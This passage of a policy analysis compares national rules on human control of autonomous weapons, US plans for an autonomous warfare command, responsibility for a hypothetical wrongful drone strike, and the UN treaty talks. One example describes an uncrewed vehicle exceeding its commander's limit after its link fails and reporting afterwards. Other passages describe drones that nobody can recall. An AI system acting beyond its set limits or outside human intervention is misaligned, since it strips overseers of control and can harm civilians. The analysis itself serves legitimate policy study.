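JSP 936 is written mainly for people who develop, buy and approve AI. The 2018 concept note contains more about supervising machines in a fight, but it is only guidance for planners. It makes humans responsible for judging risk. Commanders would apply mission command by raising or lowering automation as the risk changes, so a drone might act freely over open sea and ask for instructions near a port.

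The Ministry of Defence also addresses how many machines one person can handle. British Army doctrine already advises commanders to have no more than five subordinate groupings. In trials in 2016, operators could manage four or five uncrewed systems at once if none needed concentrated attention. When an operator had to fly one drone through difficult terrain and threats, it took all their attention and they ignored the others, intentionally or not. Other trials found that one person could control 80 or more drones if the swarm appeared as a single entity. Like the American OFFSET trial, this is evidence that one person can direct many drones, but it doesn't show that one person could judge 80 attacks.

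The note recommends alarms that sound early enough for people to understand a problem and act. It also recommends limits on what each person may do with a shared machine. A watchkeeper in an operations room might briefly take control of a drone's camera to point out a target, but could not fly the aircraft. Armed forces could use the same method to separate permission to move a wingman from permission to fire its missile. The note also warns of the triage trap, in which software filters out all but one choice and leaves only "the illusion of a human made decision".

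The Royal Air Force's strategy calls "loyal wingman" an outdated term and prefers "autonomous collaborative platform". The service wants drones that carry out tasks "without continuous human control" and recognise targets automatically, but the strategy leaves the debate on their "ethical and legal employment" to be resolved later. For high-risk operations, the service expects that it may have to "modify, adjust, or dispense with" some of the normal process for acquiring equipment. JSP 936 came out later that year and is compulsory, so a squadron in a hurry could not ignore it, although it might ask to adapt some requirements.

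The questions are becoming more urgent because the UK government announced more than £5 billion for drones over four years in June 2026. The announcement, *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, includes up to 24 armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters by 2030, a demonstrator for a British wingman by the same year, and large underwater vessels for hunting submarines. It does not cover who will approve the drones' shots. The current public rules require somebody to be accountable for the drone, but they do not specify whether an Apache crew must approve each attack.

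### The narrow bans of France and China

The British concept note warns against defining autonomy in law too early. Nevada's first law on driverless cars covered vehicles in which AI replaced human decisions, which accidentally restricted sales of ordinary vehicles with anti-lock brakes and crash avoidance. The state soon repealed it. French and Chinese definitions may instead be too narrow. Both countries reject fully autonomous lethal weapons, but their definitions probably cover few weapons that an armed force would want.

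Florence Parly, then France's defence minister, said in April 2019 that France would not entrust decisions over life and death to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. In April 2021 the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister, proposed rejecting weapons that can change their own rules for engaging targets, beyond the framework people have set, and act without any assessment of the situation by the military command.

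The committee accepted what it called partially autonomous lethal weapon systems. Commanders may let these systems identify, classify and engage targets within limits of time and space, but must keep assessing the situation themselves. The design must include safeguards against failure and misuse. The committee also wanted research on autonomy to continue, partly so that France could defend itself against other countries' weapons.

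Under the French definition, the test-case wingman would probably count as partially autonomous, because people set the area and the aircraft model, and the software can't change either. Under US policy, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon. French and American officers could therefore both reject "fully autonomous weapons" but mean different things by the term. The French condition that commanders keep assessing the situation is still a real restriction, because a drone that has lost its link would have trouble meeting it.

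The committee's opinion is advisory, but French diplomats have used the same distinction in Geneva. France plans a combat drone to accompany its Rafale fighters from about 2033, but it does not appear to have published a procedure specifying who must approve such a weapon.

China's definition is narrower still. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by Gerald Mako, takes it from a working paper that China submitted to the Geneva talks in 2022. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

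- it is lethal;
- it is fully autonomous, so nobody can intervene;
- nobody can terminate it;
- its effects are indiscriminate;
- it evolves in an uncontrolled way.

China would ban only weapons that have all five features. An engineer can therefore take a weapon out of the banned category by removing any one of them, for example by freezing its software before launch so that it can't evolve.

China's definition of an unacceptable weapon is narrow. Nobody could intervene in an attack by later examples of Russia's V2U drone that had no radio, or call them off, but these drones would meet the definition only if they also evolved in flight and struck indiscriminately.

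The fourth condition weakens the ban further. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, and China has joined the treaty that states this rule. Any weapon that met all five conditions would therefore already be unlawful, so the ban would add little or nothing.

Drafting a better list is not easy, though. A ban on any weapon with just one of the features would cover every rifle, because rifles are lethal. A ban on lethal weapons that nobody can stop after launch would cover many ordinary homing missiles. Still, a state that wanted a meaningful limit could drop the conditions about evolution and indiscriminate effects, and exempt missiles that people have aimed at a chosen target.

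Weapons outside the banned category need "appropriate" human involvement, and Chinese delegates insist that these weapons stay "always under human control". Mako considers this closer to human-on-the-loop supervision than to approval of each attack. China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe" and reveals very little about how it reviews its own weapons.

### What Chinese officers write

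Chinese military authors put much more emphasis on winning. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) reports that *The Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a book from China's National Defence University, describes "intelligentised" warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. This means war that depends on AI, autonomy and large amounts of data. The concept builds on "informatisation", the idea of war centred on information networks, which had shaped Chinese military thinking since the 1990s.

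Mayer calls the book a decisive turn in doctrine. The book is strong evidence of what the university teaches senior officers, but weaker evidence of what units must do, because they are not bound by a textbook. The outline for joint operations that China's Central Military Commission issued in November 2020 would be a better guide, but its text is secret. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on books and journals, whose authors may be arguing for a change that commanders have not accepted.

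Annahar's *The rise of algorithmic war* summarises a RAND analysis of these writings. Much of the work since 2024 is about using AI to make "killing chains" more effective, and it largely ignores risks that Western authors discuss. This does not strictly contradict the diplomats' position, since a person can still supervise a fast kill chain. But the Chinese diplomatic papers don't explain what "appropriate" involvement means for a swarm, and the military ones apparently offer little guidance.

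Some Chinese authors defend the human role. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), Wang Ronghui, formerly associated with the Academy of Armored Forces Engineering, accepts that human-machine teams fight more efficiently but thinks victory needs human initiative and creativity. Unlike a legal duty, this argument from effectiveness would no longer give commanders a reason to keep a person involved if machines became more creative than officers.

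There is less on record about wingmen. China has shown a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, whose second crew member could direct drones, and a Chinese manufacturer displayed the FH-97A, a jet built to accompany fighters, at the 2022 Zhuhai air show. These displays show what the aircraft might carry, but no public Chinese text appears to establish whether the second crew member would have to approve each shot.

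### Control at every stage in Australia and NATO

Australia has tried to present control over a weapon as a series of steps rather than a single moment. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, it described a "system of control" that starts with the law and the weapon's design. The system continues through testing, legal review, training and the choice of a weapon for a mission, then covers the rules of engagement and an evaluation after the attack. British ministers used similar language in an earlier written answer on Parallel Parliament, where they promised human involvement "across the system lifecycle from development to deployment".

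Like Longo's proposal for swarms, this suits machines that people can hardly control during a mission, such as the Ghost Shark. But the paper sets no minimum for any stage, so an official could use thorough testing and training to justify an attack that nobody watched. A critic would have no clear rule in the paper to cite against it.

The paper describes Australia's controls but creates no new duties. Australia must carry out the legal review, however, because it has joined Additional Protocol I. In 2021, Australian defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which groups the questions a project should answer under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It is a technical report, not government policy. Australia has flown the armed MQ-28 but does not appear to have published a rule on who must give approval before the drone fires.

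NATO's position is harder to describe because its members own most of the weapons and approve them under their own rules. In October 2021 the allies adopted six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, which matters most for drones, means that people can detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for instance by disengaging or deactivating the system. A submarine that nobody can contact could satisfy this only by detecting its own fault and shutting itself down, which faulty software may fail to do.

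Under NATO's official definition, which the Royal Air Force reproduces, an autonomous system works "within defined parameters" but may follow a "potentially unpredictable course of action". Humans then exercise much of their control by setting those parameters, as they did for the American wingman in the July test.

Doctrine for loyal wingmen is still at an early stage. *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026) is a roadmap for NATO wingmen from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a multinational centre in Germany that advises the alliance. Its first line of effort is to codify doctrine and tactics, which suggests that NATO has not yet settled them. The roadmap does not require any member to buy or organise anything, and only the summary is public. Semafor reports that several NATO countries besides Britain are debating whether to relax their ethical limits, so a common doctrine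 may have to accommodate members that disagree about when a person must choose the target.

### Russia and Israel

Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons but rejects "meaningful human control" as a legal standard because it considers the phrase political. In papers for the Geneva talks, it has listed other means of control: making the weapons more reliable, limiting their targets, restricting the time, area and scale of their use, and making sure that an operator can intervene or switch them off. Russia wants each state to choose among such methods and does not regard direct control as the only option.

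In 2022 the Russian defence ministry also adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. It sets out general principles for the armed forces, but a drone unit could not use it to work out who may approve an attack.

The V2U drones without radios are hard to reconcile with the idea that an operator can intervene. Russia could reply that it had limited their targets and area, and that its position allows it to use those limits instead of a radio link. By that standard, even the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia may have been under human control.

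Israel has published even less about its machines. In Geneva it has preferred "appropriate" human judgment to meaningful human control, a position close to the American one. Its delegates have argued that people will apply this judgment throughout a weapon's life, including when they decide to develop and use it.

The most specific Israeli statement concerns software that helps find targets. In June 2024, after press reports about its use in Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces stated that the software does not replace analysts, who must check independently that each target is lawful and meets military directives. Intelligence officers quoted by +972 Magazine that April had said checks took about 20 seconds. The military disputed the magazine's account, and outsiders cannot tell which is correct without the military's records. Neither account shows what a person must approve when an Israeli swarm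 or ground robot attacks.

### The public texts compared

| Force | Human involvement | Approval of a new system | Ruled out | Status of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Meaningful human control through context-appropriate involvement | The service, the ministry, the Second Permanent Secretary or ministers, depending on risk | Use without that involvement, but no type of weapon | JSP 936 binds ministry staff, who may adapt some requirements; the 2018 note advises |
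| France | Commanders set limits and keep assessing the situation | No specific public procedure | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | Ministerial commitment (2019) and advisory opinion (2021) |
| Australia | Controls at each stage, from design to evaluation | Legal review; no public equivalent of the American senior review | No type beyond existing law | The 2019 paper is descriptive; the legal review is compulsory |
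| NATO | Human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate | Each member decides | No type beyond existing law | Agreed principles (2021) and an advisory roadmap (2026) |
| China | "Appropriate" involvement | Not public | Weapons with all five features | Diplomatic position (2022); joint doctrine is secret |
| Russia | Control by means that each state chooses | Not public | No type beyond existing law | Diplomatic position and general concept (2022) |
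| Israel | "Appropriate" human judgment | Not public | No type beyond existing law | Official statements, with no public directive |

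## Who commands the machines and who answers for what they do

None of these texts settles where the machines belong within an armed force. The force can spread them among existing combat units, so that a brigade has its own drones and a fighter squadron its own wingmen, or put them under a separate command. The choice affects who sets a machine's limits and who is accountable when it kills the wrong people.

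### Existing units or a separate command

A brigade commander usually has authority to use force in the brigade's area, knows where its troops are and can change a drone's limits within minutes. If the drones belonged to a separate command, someone would first have to settle whether their crews took orders from the brigade or from their own headquarters.

The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) makes this case to the Senate. It quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who warns that a command built around one technology could separate the machines from "the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight". The association campaigns for the Air Force, so it has an interest in keeping drones in that service. But a wingman that protects a fighter would be harder to use if its controller and the pilot answered to different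 commanders.

The main argument for a separate command is expertise. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, has said that new drone technology can appear before an army has finished buying the previous generation. Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes him and sees a chance to develop vehicles, sensors, radio links and software together. A specialist command could also pass on a lesson about jamming to every crew within days. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, wants such a command to standardise how all the services use these machines in combat, according to Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*

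The commander of an operation and that commander's superiors would keep authority over the rules of engagement (ROE), even if a specialist command owned the machines. The specialist command could draft standard limits for a type of drone, but the operation's commander would still have to adapt them to a particular town or stretch of sea.

In 2024 Ukraine made the Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of its armed forces, while ordinary brigades kept their own drone units. According to Ryan, the branch develops drones, uses them in combat and carries out long-range strikes. This division seems sensible because a strike deep inside Russia needs far less coordination with any one brigade than an attack beside a Ukrainian trench does.

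### Southern Command's drone unit

U.S. Southern Command leads American forces in Central and South America and the Caribbean. On 21 April 2026 its commander, Gen. Francis Donovan, ordered the creation of a subordinate Autonomous Warfare Command, according to the command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The new unit is meant to disrupt drug cartels and respond to natural disasters, as CSIS's *Autonomy and Affordable Mass in Latin America and the Caribbean* explains. It will help to acquire the machines and also use them; a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it would "employ" autonomous, semi-autonomous and unmanned platforms (*Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess*, 2026).

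This arrangement avoids most of Deptula's objection, because one general commands both the drones and the operations they join. Three days after creating the unit, U.S. Southern Command announced that a joint task force had carried out a lethal strike on a vessel at the direction of Donovan, the regional commander. The announcement does not credit the new unit with the strike or mention an autonomous weapon.

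### What the four-star command would control

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM), which would serve all the regional commands. It does not exist yet. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth gave a team called Project Agincourt a year to prepare it. Owen West, on leave as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

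In a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, West and Strasiser set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start work with a basic capability. They also set three earlier deadlines:

- by 4 December 2026, send instructions to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics;
- by 31 December, consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and its "service-like authorities";
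- by 7 January 2027, send President Trump a nominee for commander.

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether it met the first of these.

Most of the documented powers concern equipment. Project Agincourt belongs to an office that Hegseth created in June with the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The office covers smaller aerial drones, unmanned submarines, ground robots and swarming software, but not existing major programmes. It can redirect money, decide when systems are ready for mass production and stop them from reaching troops. It can also direct staff from other parts of the Pentagon, but this power "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces".

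It is less clear whether AUTOWARCOM itself would direct operations. According to Ryan, under Hegseth's September memo the command would get its own people, budget and buying powers, and would support the regional commands. MeriTalk reports an October letter in which West and Strasiser wrote that regional commanders would choose their own mix of systems and must be able to use them in combat. Both documents suggest that regional commanders would keep control of operations. But the approved mission statement includes delivering "persistent combat power", which could mean supplying forces or directing them.

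| Power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying equipment and setting technical standards | The June office already has these powers for the systems it covers. AUTOWARCOM may need Congress to grant it similar ones. |
| Stopping a system from reaching troops | The June office can do this where the law allows. |
| Training and careers | The services are to create career fields for robotics. |
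| Commanding machines in an operation | The plans point to regional commanders, but no public order settles it. |
| Setting ROE | The existing chain of command applies. No published plan gives AUTOWARCOM a role. |

The Senate committee's draft defence bill, as quoted in Arms Control Today, would permit a similar command and make it responsible for "operational employment through other combatant commands". The word "through" suggests that regional commanders would run the operations. American law similarly puts special operations under the regional commander unless the president or the Secretary directs otherwise. If Congress copied that exception, AUTOWARCOM could sometimes command attacks itself.

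Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, thinks it would be "a very bad idea" for the command to take over drone operations from the services. He prefers an agency that develops equipment and hands it over to them, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*. The Army is already combining the two approaches. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the Army is creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and giving central authority over buying to one official, but placing autonomous units within its aviation, armour, engineer and other formations.

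Congress may not pass the law or provide the money that the new autonomous command needs. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds depend on a separate budget bill whose passage is in doubt. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in the annual defense authorization bill (NDAA) looked tenuous, pointing to signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee.

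Hegseth may not need a new law to create the command. Vincent writes that he does, but Greenberg Traurig argues that the president can establish it under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm its commander, and special buying powers may need legislation. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to West and Strasiser's November memo.

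### One wrongful strike

Suppose an American unit uses an armed drone at night to hunt rocket launchers along a road. The software selects a target, shows it to an operator and fires after 20 seconds unless the operator stops it. The drone has passed the senior review. One night it destroys a lorry carrying a water-drilling rig and kills the four people inside.

Investigators find that the operator was supervising three drones and looked at the image for six seconds. A report about the drilling crew had reached headquarters that afternoon, but nobody removed the site from the drone's area. The maker had told the Pentagon that the software mistook one drilling rig in 50 for a launcher in night tests.

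The operator probably did not commit a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker intends to do so, but the operator believed the lorry was a launcher. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, which do not require that intent. Prosecutors would have to show that a reasonably careful operator would have stopped the drone. That would be difficult if two other alerts were open and automation bias was a foreseeable result of the training. It would be much easier if the operator had recognised the drill and let the countdown run out, because the operator's job was to stop mistakes.

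The commander chose the road, the hours and the number of drones per operator. A commander who had read the report and still left the site inside the area could realistically face a charge of dereliction, and possibly a more serious one. If the staff never passed the report on, they would be mainly at fault, unless the commander had set up no way for such reports to change a drone's limits.

The defence of the officials who approved the drone would depend mainly on what they did with the test result. They would have a good defence if they had required units to keep the drone away from drilling sites. Leaving the result out of the instructions would weaken their defence and strengthen the commander's. Even then, a prosecution seems unlikely, because they made their decision months earlier and did not choose the road. They would be more likely to lose their posts.

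The maker could rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Under *Boyle*, a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only it knew about. This maker disclosed its test result. If it had hidden the result, it would lose this defence, and the government might sue it for fraud.

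The victims' families would still struggle to win in an American court. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1992 because the claims arose from combat.

The United States is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it owes reparation if they break the law of war. This holds even if no individual committed a crime, so ignoring the report could be enough if doing so breached the duty to take precautions. In practice, payment often depends on politics. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the airliner's Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

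### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be guilty because of crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, this command responsibility has three main elements:

- the commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime;
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

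The United States has not joined the court but has long applied the principle. An American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945 for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines.

The rule fits the drone strike badly because it applies only if a subordinate commits a crime. Software can't commit one, and the operator made an honest mistake, so there may be no crime for the commander to prevent or punish, however careless the commander was. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander for the commander's own decisions.

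Deciding what a commander "should have known" about software is also difficult. An officer can notice that a company of soldiers has become brutal, but can't discover an error rate by watching a few successful missions. It seems fair to expect commanders to read about the known failures in the instructions, but not to find flaws that the maker and the Pentagon's testers missed. After the first wrongful strike, the commander knows much more, so sending the same drone out the next night with the same settings would be far harder to excuse, though it might still not count as command responsibility.

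A separate drone command would make it harder to determine who had control. If the crew belonged to AUTOWARCOM but flew the mission for a regional commander, the regional commander could have cancelled the strike, while AUTOWARCOM could discipline the crew and withdraw the software. International courts look for a real ability to prevent or punish, not just a formal position, so both commanders might have had enough control. Each would also have an incentive to blame the other. Written orders should specify who can change the limits, who can ground the drones and who investigates a mistake.

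### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that we could not fairly hold anyone responsible for killings by some autonomous weapons. He believes that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could say they had warned the military about the risk, and that a machine that learns from experience will do things they can neither predict nor control. The commander never ordered the attack, and the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who can choose to kill but whom we can't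 hold fully responsible.

The usual reply is that a person always decides to deploy the weapon. Schmitt argued in 2013 that people who programmed a weapon to commit war crimes would answer for it, and so would their commanders if the commanders should have known and did nothing. Deveraux's claim that a human is always in the loop rests on the same idea.

The reply is more convincing than Sparrow's argument in the case of the drone strike. The maker had measured this kind of software failure, the officials had seen it, and the commander's staff could have prevented it by moving a boundary. People are therefore still responsible for the strike, though the responsibility is divided among them.

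Suppose instead that there was no report about the drilling crew, that reasonable tests had not revealed the problem, and that any careful operator would have mistaken the lorry for a launcher. A person still decided to deploy the drone, but that doesn't show that they did anything wrong. If the commander took every reasonable precaution, punishing them for the four deaths would be unfair, as Sparrow argues.

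This problem is older than autonomous weapons. Even when people select the target and fire, an attack can cause harm without anyone being guilty of a crime. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of those involved but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that they had not known they were attacking a hospital.

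Autonomous weapons could make such cases more common, but their mistakes are also easier to count. Suppose 200 lorries use the road each night and the software mistakes one in 2,000 for a launcher. Over 30 nights, it would misidentify about three lorries. If operators stop two of every three resulting strikes, the patrols would lead on average to one wrongful strike a month. The commander could know this risk before the first patrol, even though nobody could know which lorry the drone would hit.

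The commander can therefore answer for accepting that risk, even if nobody is to blame for the particular mistake. If the launchers were killing hundreds of people, accepting the risk might be lawful and reasonable. The state would still owe the families an explanation and, at least morally, compensation. It should also correct the software, which has one advantage over correcting a person's mistake because the fix can reach every drone.

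### The records an investigation would need

Investigators can divide responsibility this way only if they can reconstruct what the drone detected, what the operator saw and what everyone knew beforehand.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| What did the drone detect? | Original images and sensor data from before, during and after the strike |
| Why did the software select the lorry? | The exact software version, its settings, the score it gave the lorry and the threshold |
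| What did the operator know? | A recording of the screen, the operator's inputs and any alerts from the other two drones |
| Could anyone have stopped the attack? | Link delays, abort orders and the last moment at which an abort would have worked |
| What had the commander allowed? | The mission file, the ROE in force and the intelligence reports, with the times at which staff opened them |
| What had officials approved? | Test results, conditions of use and later software updates |

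Section 929 of the U.S. Senate committee's defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would make the Pentagon keep all records of American maritime strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. These include videos, chat logs, aircrew debriefings, execute orders and legal opinions. Similar records of the drone strike would show what people ordered and discussed, but probably not why the software chose the lorry. The House committee's bill would create a programme to report and analyse AI failures across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. That could reveal whether other units had seen the same mistake.

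Investigators should also be able to run the original sensor data through the same version of the software. If it selects the lorry again, they can change one thing at a time, such as the angle of the drill, to find the cause. An update installed the next morning could make this impossible unless someone keeps the old version. The Pentagon's contract with the maker should guarantee access to that version, even if the code is a trade secret.

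The clocks on the drone and at the operator's station must agree to well under a second, because an error of a few seconds could make a timely abort order look late. Investigators also need records of the attacks the operator stopped. An operator who rejected 30 of the last 100 targets was probably checking them, while one who approved all 100 may have stopped checking.

The unit under investigation should not hold the only copy of the records. A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys the records in its memory. To preserve them, it would have to transmit the image and the score before impact, which a drone without a radio can't do.

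## The dispute over binding rules on human control

Investigators can judge a wrongful strike only by rules that existed when it happened. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them, and governments have argued for more than a decade about whether one should. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

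### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). In a working paper from August, the ICRC (2026) also proposes that all other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships. They could not attack a bridge or a house, even when the enemy's use of it has made it a military objective.

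The ICRC's proposed rules would leave some autonomous weapons legal. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, gave the example of a warship's missile defences in an AFP interview, which Head Topics carried as *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. Sailors oversee these systems without approving each shot, but Gisel considers the risk relatively limited because the ship is at sea and missiles have identifiable signatures. He is more worried about loitering munitions that search for an enemy radar, since the radar might be on a structure that civilians also use. If a weapon targets people, a soldier could also surrender or be wounded after someone has activated it.

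Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The second category could be broader than the ICRC's category of unpredictable weapons, because a weapon can behave as expected and still be impossible to stop after launch.

The ICRC argues that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but leaves some questions open, and that clearer rules would spare developers costly redesigns. Companies have some reason to agree, because a manufacturer that sells to both Britain and the United States has to satisfy two loosely defined standards of human involvement.

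### The case for existing law

The United States, Russia and several other countries consider existing law sufficient. It already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon and prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target. Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu* reports that the United States also cited benefits of autonomous weapons, including precision, during the 2021 talks. If such weapons become more accurate than people, a ban based on today's software could increase civilian deaths.

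In 2021 the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct as an alternative to binding rules, but it received little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Campaigners objected that voluntary measures would create no new law and would allow widespread use of autonomous weapons.

The argument that existing law is sufficient is strong when a weapon clearly cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It is less convincing when the weapon usually can, because the law of war does not specify how much a commander must know about an attack that software will start hours later. One country could require a person to approve every target, another could let a drone choose its own targets in a town until nightfall, and both could claim to have taken feasible precautions.

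### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes a third proposal, which is to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". It defines control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Under command, a person sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine decides how to carry out the task. The term goes back to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who took the idea from the directives patients write about their future medical care.

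Hepworth and colleagues argue that human control requires a constant communications link, which an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person wastes the software's speed. They also think human control fits poorly with mission command, under which officers answer for subordinates they cannot watch.

In their main example, an invented mission without a weapon, an uncrewed vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. When its wheels raise dust, the vehicle slows down by itself, because this adds only 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's report fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves the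 decision afterwards.

The vehicle exceeded its limit after the link failed because its software ranked the commander's purpose above the limit. This is sensible for an ambulance, since waiting could kill the patient. The same logic would be dangerous in a weapon, because an armed robot could attack a target outside its orders and report it later. Commanders would need to separate limits that a machine may stretch, such as travel time, from limits that it must never exceed, such as the list of targets.

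Hepworth and colleagues also accept that people may not always be able to predict what the machine will do. They would instead try to shape its decisions through constraints and preferences. The ICRC treats the same unpredictability as a reason to ban a weapon.

Command also depends on the machine interpreting an order as the commander meant it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that research on shared understanding has measured only the human side, and that nobody has properly defined the machine's side. Repeating an order correctly, as the vehicle does in their example, is weak evidence that a robot will apply it correctly in a situation the commander did not mention.

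### Where the positions part

The three sides disagree less than the public debate suggests about whether a person must approve each attack. The ICRC accepts missile defences that fire without individual approval, American policy allows some autonomous attacks, and command would delegate many decisions. They disagree mainly about human targets. A treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people would require a person to choose the human targets of every attack.

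States also disagree about whether people must check the targets that software suggests. In September 2026 the American and Russian delegations removed a provision from the CCW's draft text that would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that the draft still requires human control and judgement. A state could now argue that it had met this requirement by setting good limits, even if nobody reviewed the target.

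That argument depends on whether limits set in advance count as control. The expert group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group discussed whether people could exercise this judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects a target. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye later told the group that such wording creates no new legal standard and should not require constant direct control.

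Limits on the area and length of a mission can give a commander real control if the commander knows roughly what the machine will encounter within them. A treaty that required only "limits" would not distinguish an hour over empty sea from six hours over a town, so negotiators would need to tie those limits to the available information about civilians in the area.

The remaining dispute is whether rivals would comply. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would do little if the countries developing these weapons stayed out, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Campaigners reply that states banned landmines and cluster munitions without waiting for every military power. Those treaties greatly reduced how many countries use the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic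 states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure in a war.

A binding rule on human control would be difficult to verify, because two drones can be identical except for a software setting that determines whether they wait for approval. Russia's V2U drones without radios are an exception, because inspectors could see from the wreckage that they had no radio. A treaty that required a working radio link would therefore be easier to check than one that required good judgement, although the presence of a radio would not prove that anyone had used it.

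How much a military is disadvantaged by obeying a rule while a rival cheats depends on the rule. A ship might be hit if its crew had to approve every defensive shot, which is a good reason to exempt missile defence. A ban on software that selects people as targets would be much less of a disadvantage to a force that already has a person make those decisions.

### What real-time control would change

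Suppose a treaty required a person to follow every attack as it happened and to be able to stop it. Each type of machine would be affected differently:

- A loyal wingman would have to hold its fire whenever jamming cut the link, as the US Air Force's promise of human approval already implies.
- A swarm could still divide up its targets, but any drone that lost contact with the operator would have to break off its attack.
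- An unmanned submarine would have to be in contact when it attacked, so it could no longer wait silently off an enemy base with permission to fire.
- An armed ground robot would change least, because people already drive most of them and fire their weapons by remote control.

The treaty would also have to specify when human control may end. Without an exception for the last part of the flight, the rule would ban many homing missiles and the cheap drones used in Ukraine that lock on to a target, even though a person selects the target.

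### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript. This gave negotiators a common text before the conference, but it was weaker than earlier drafts. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, and IANS reports that they removed the requirement for weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. This was a major loss for the ICRC, whose first proposed ban concerns unpredictable weapons. The final text also dropped references to explainability and traceability, which investigators would need in order to work out why software chose a target.

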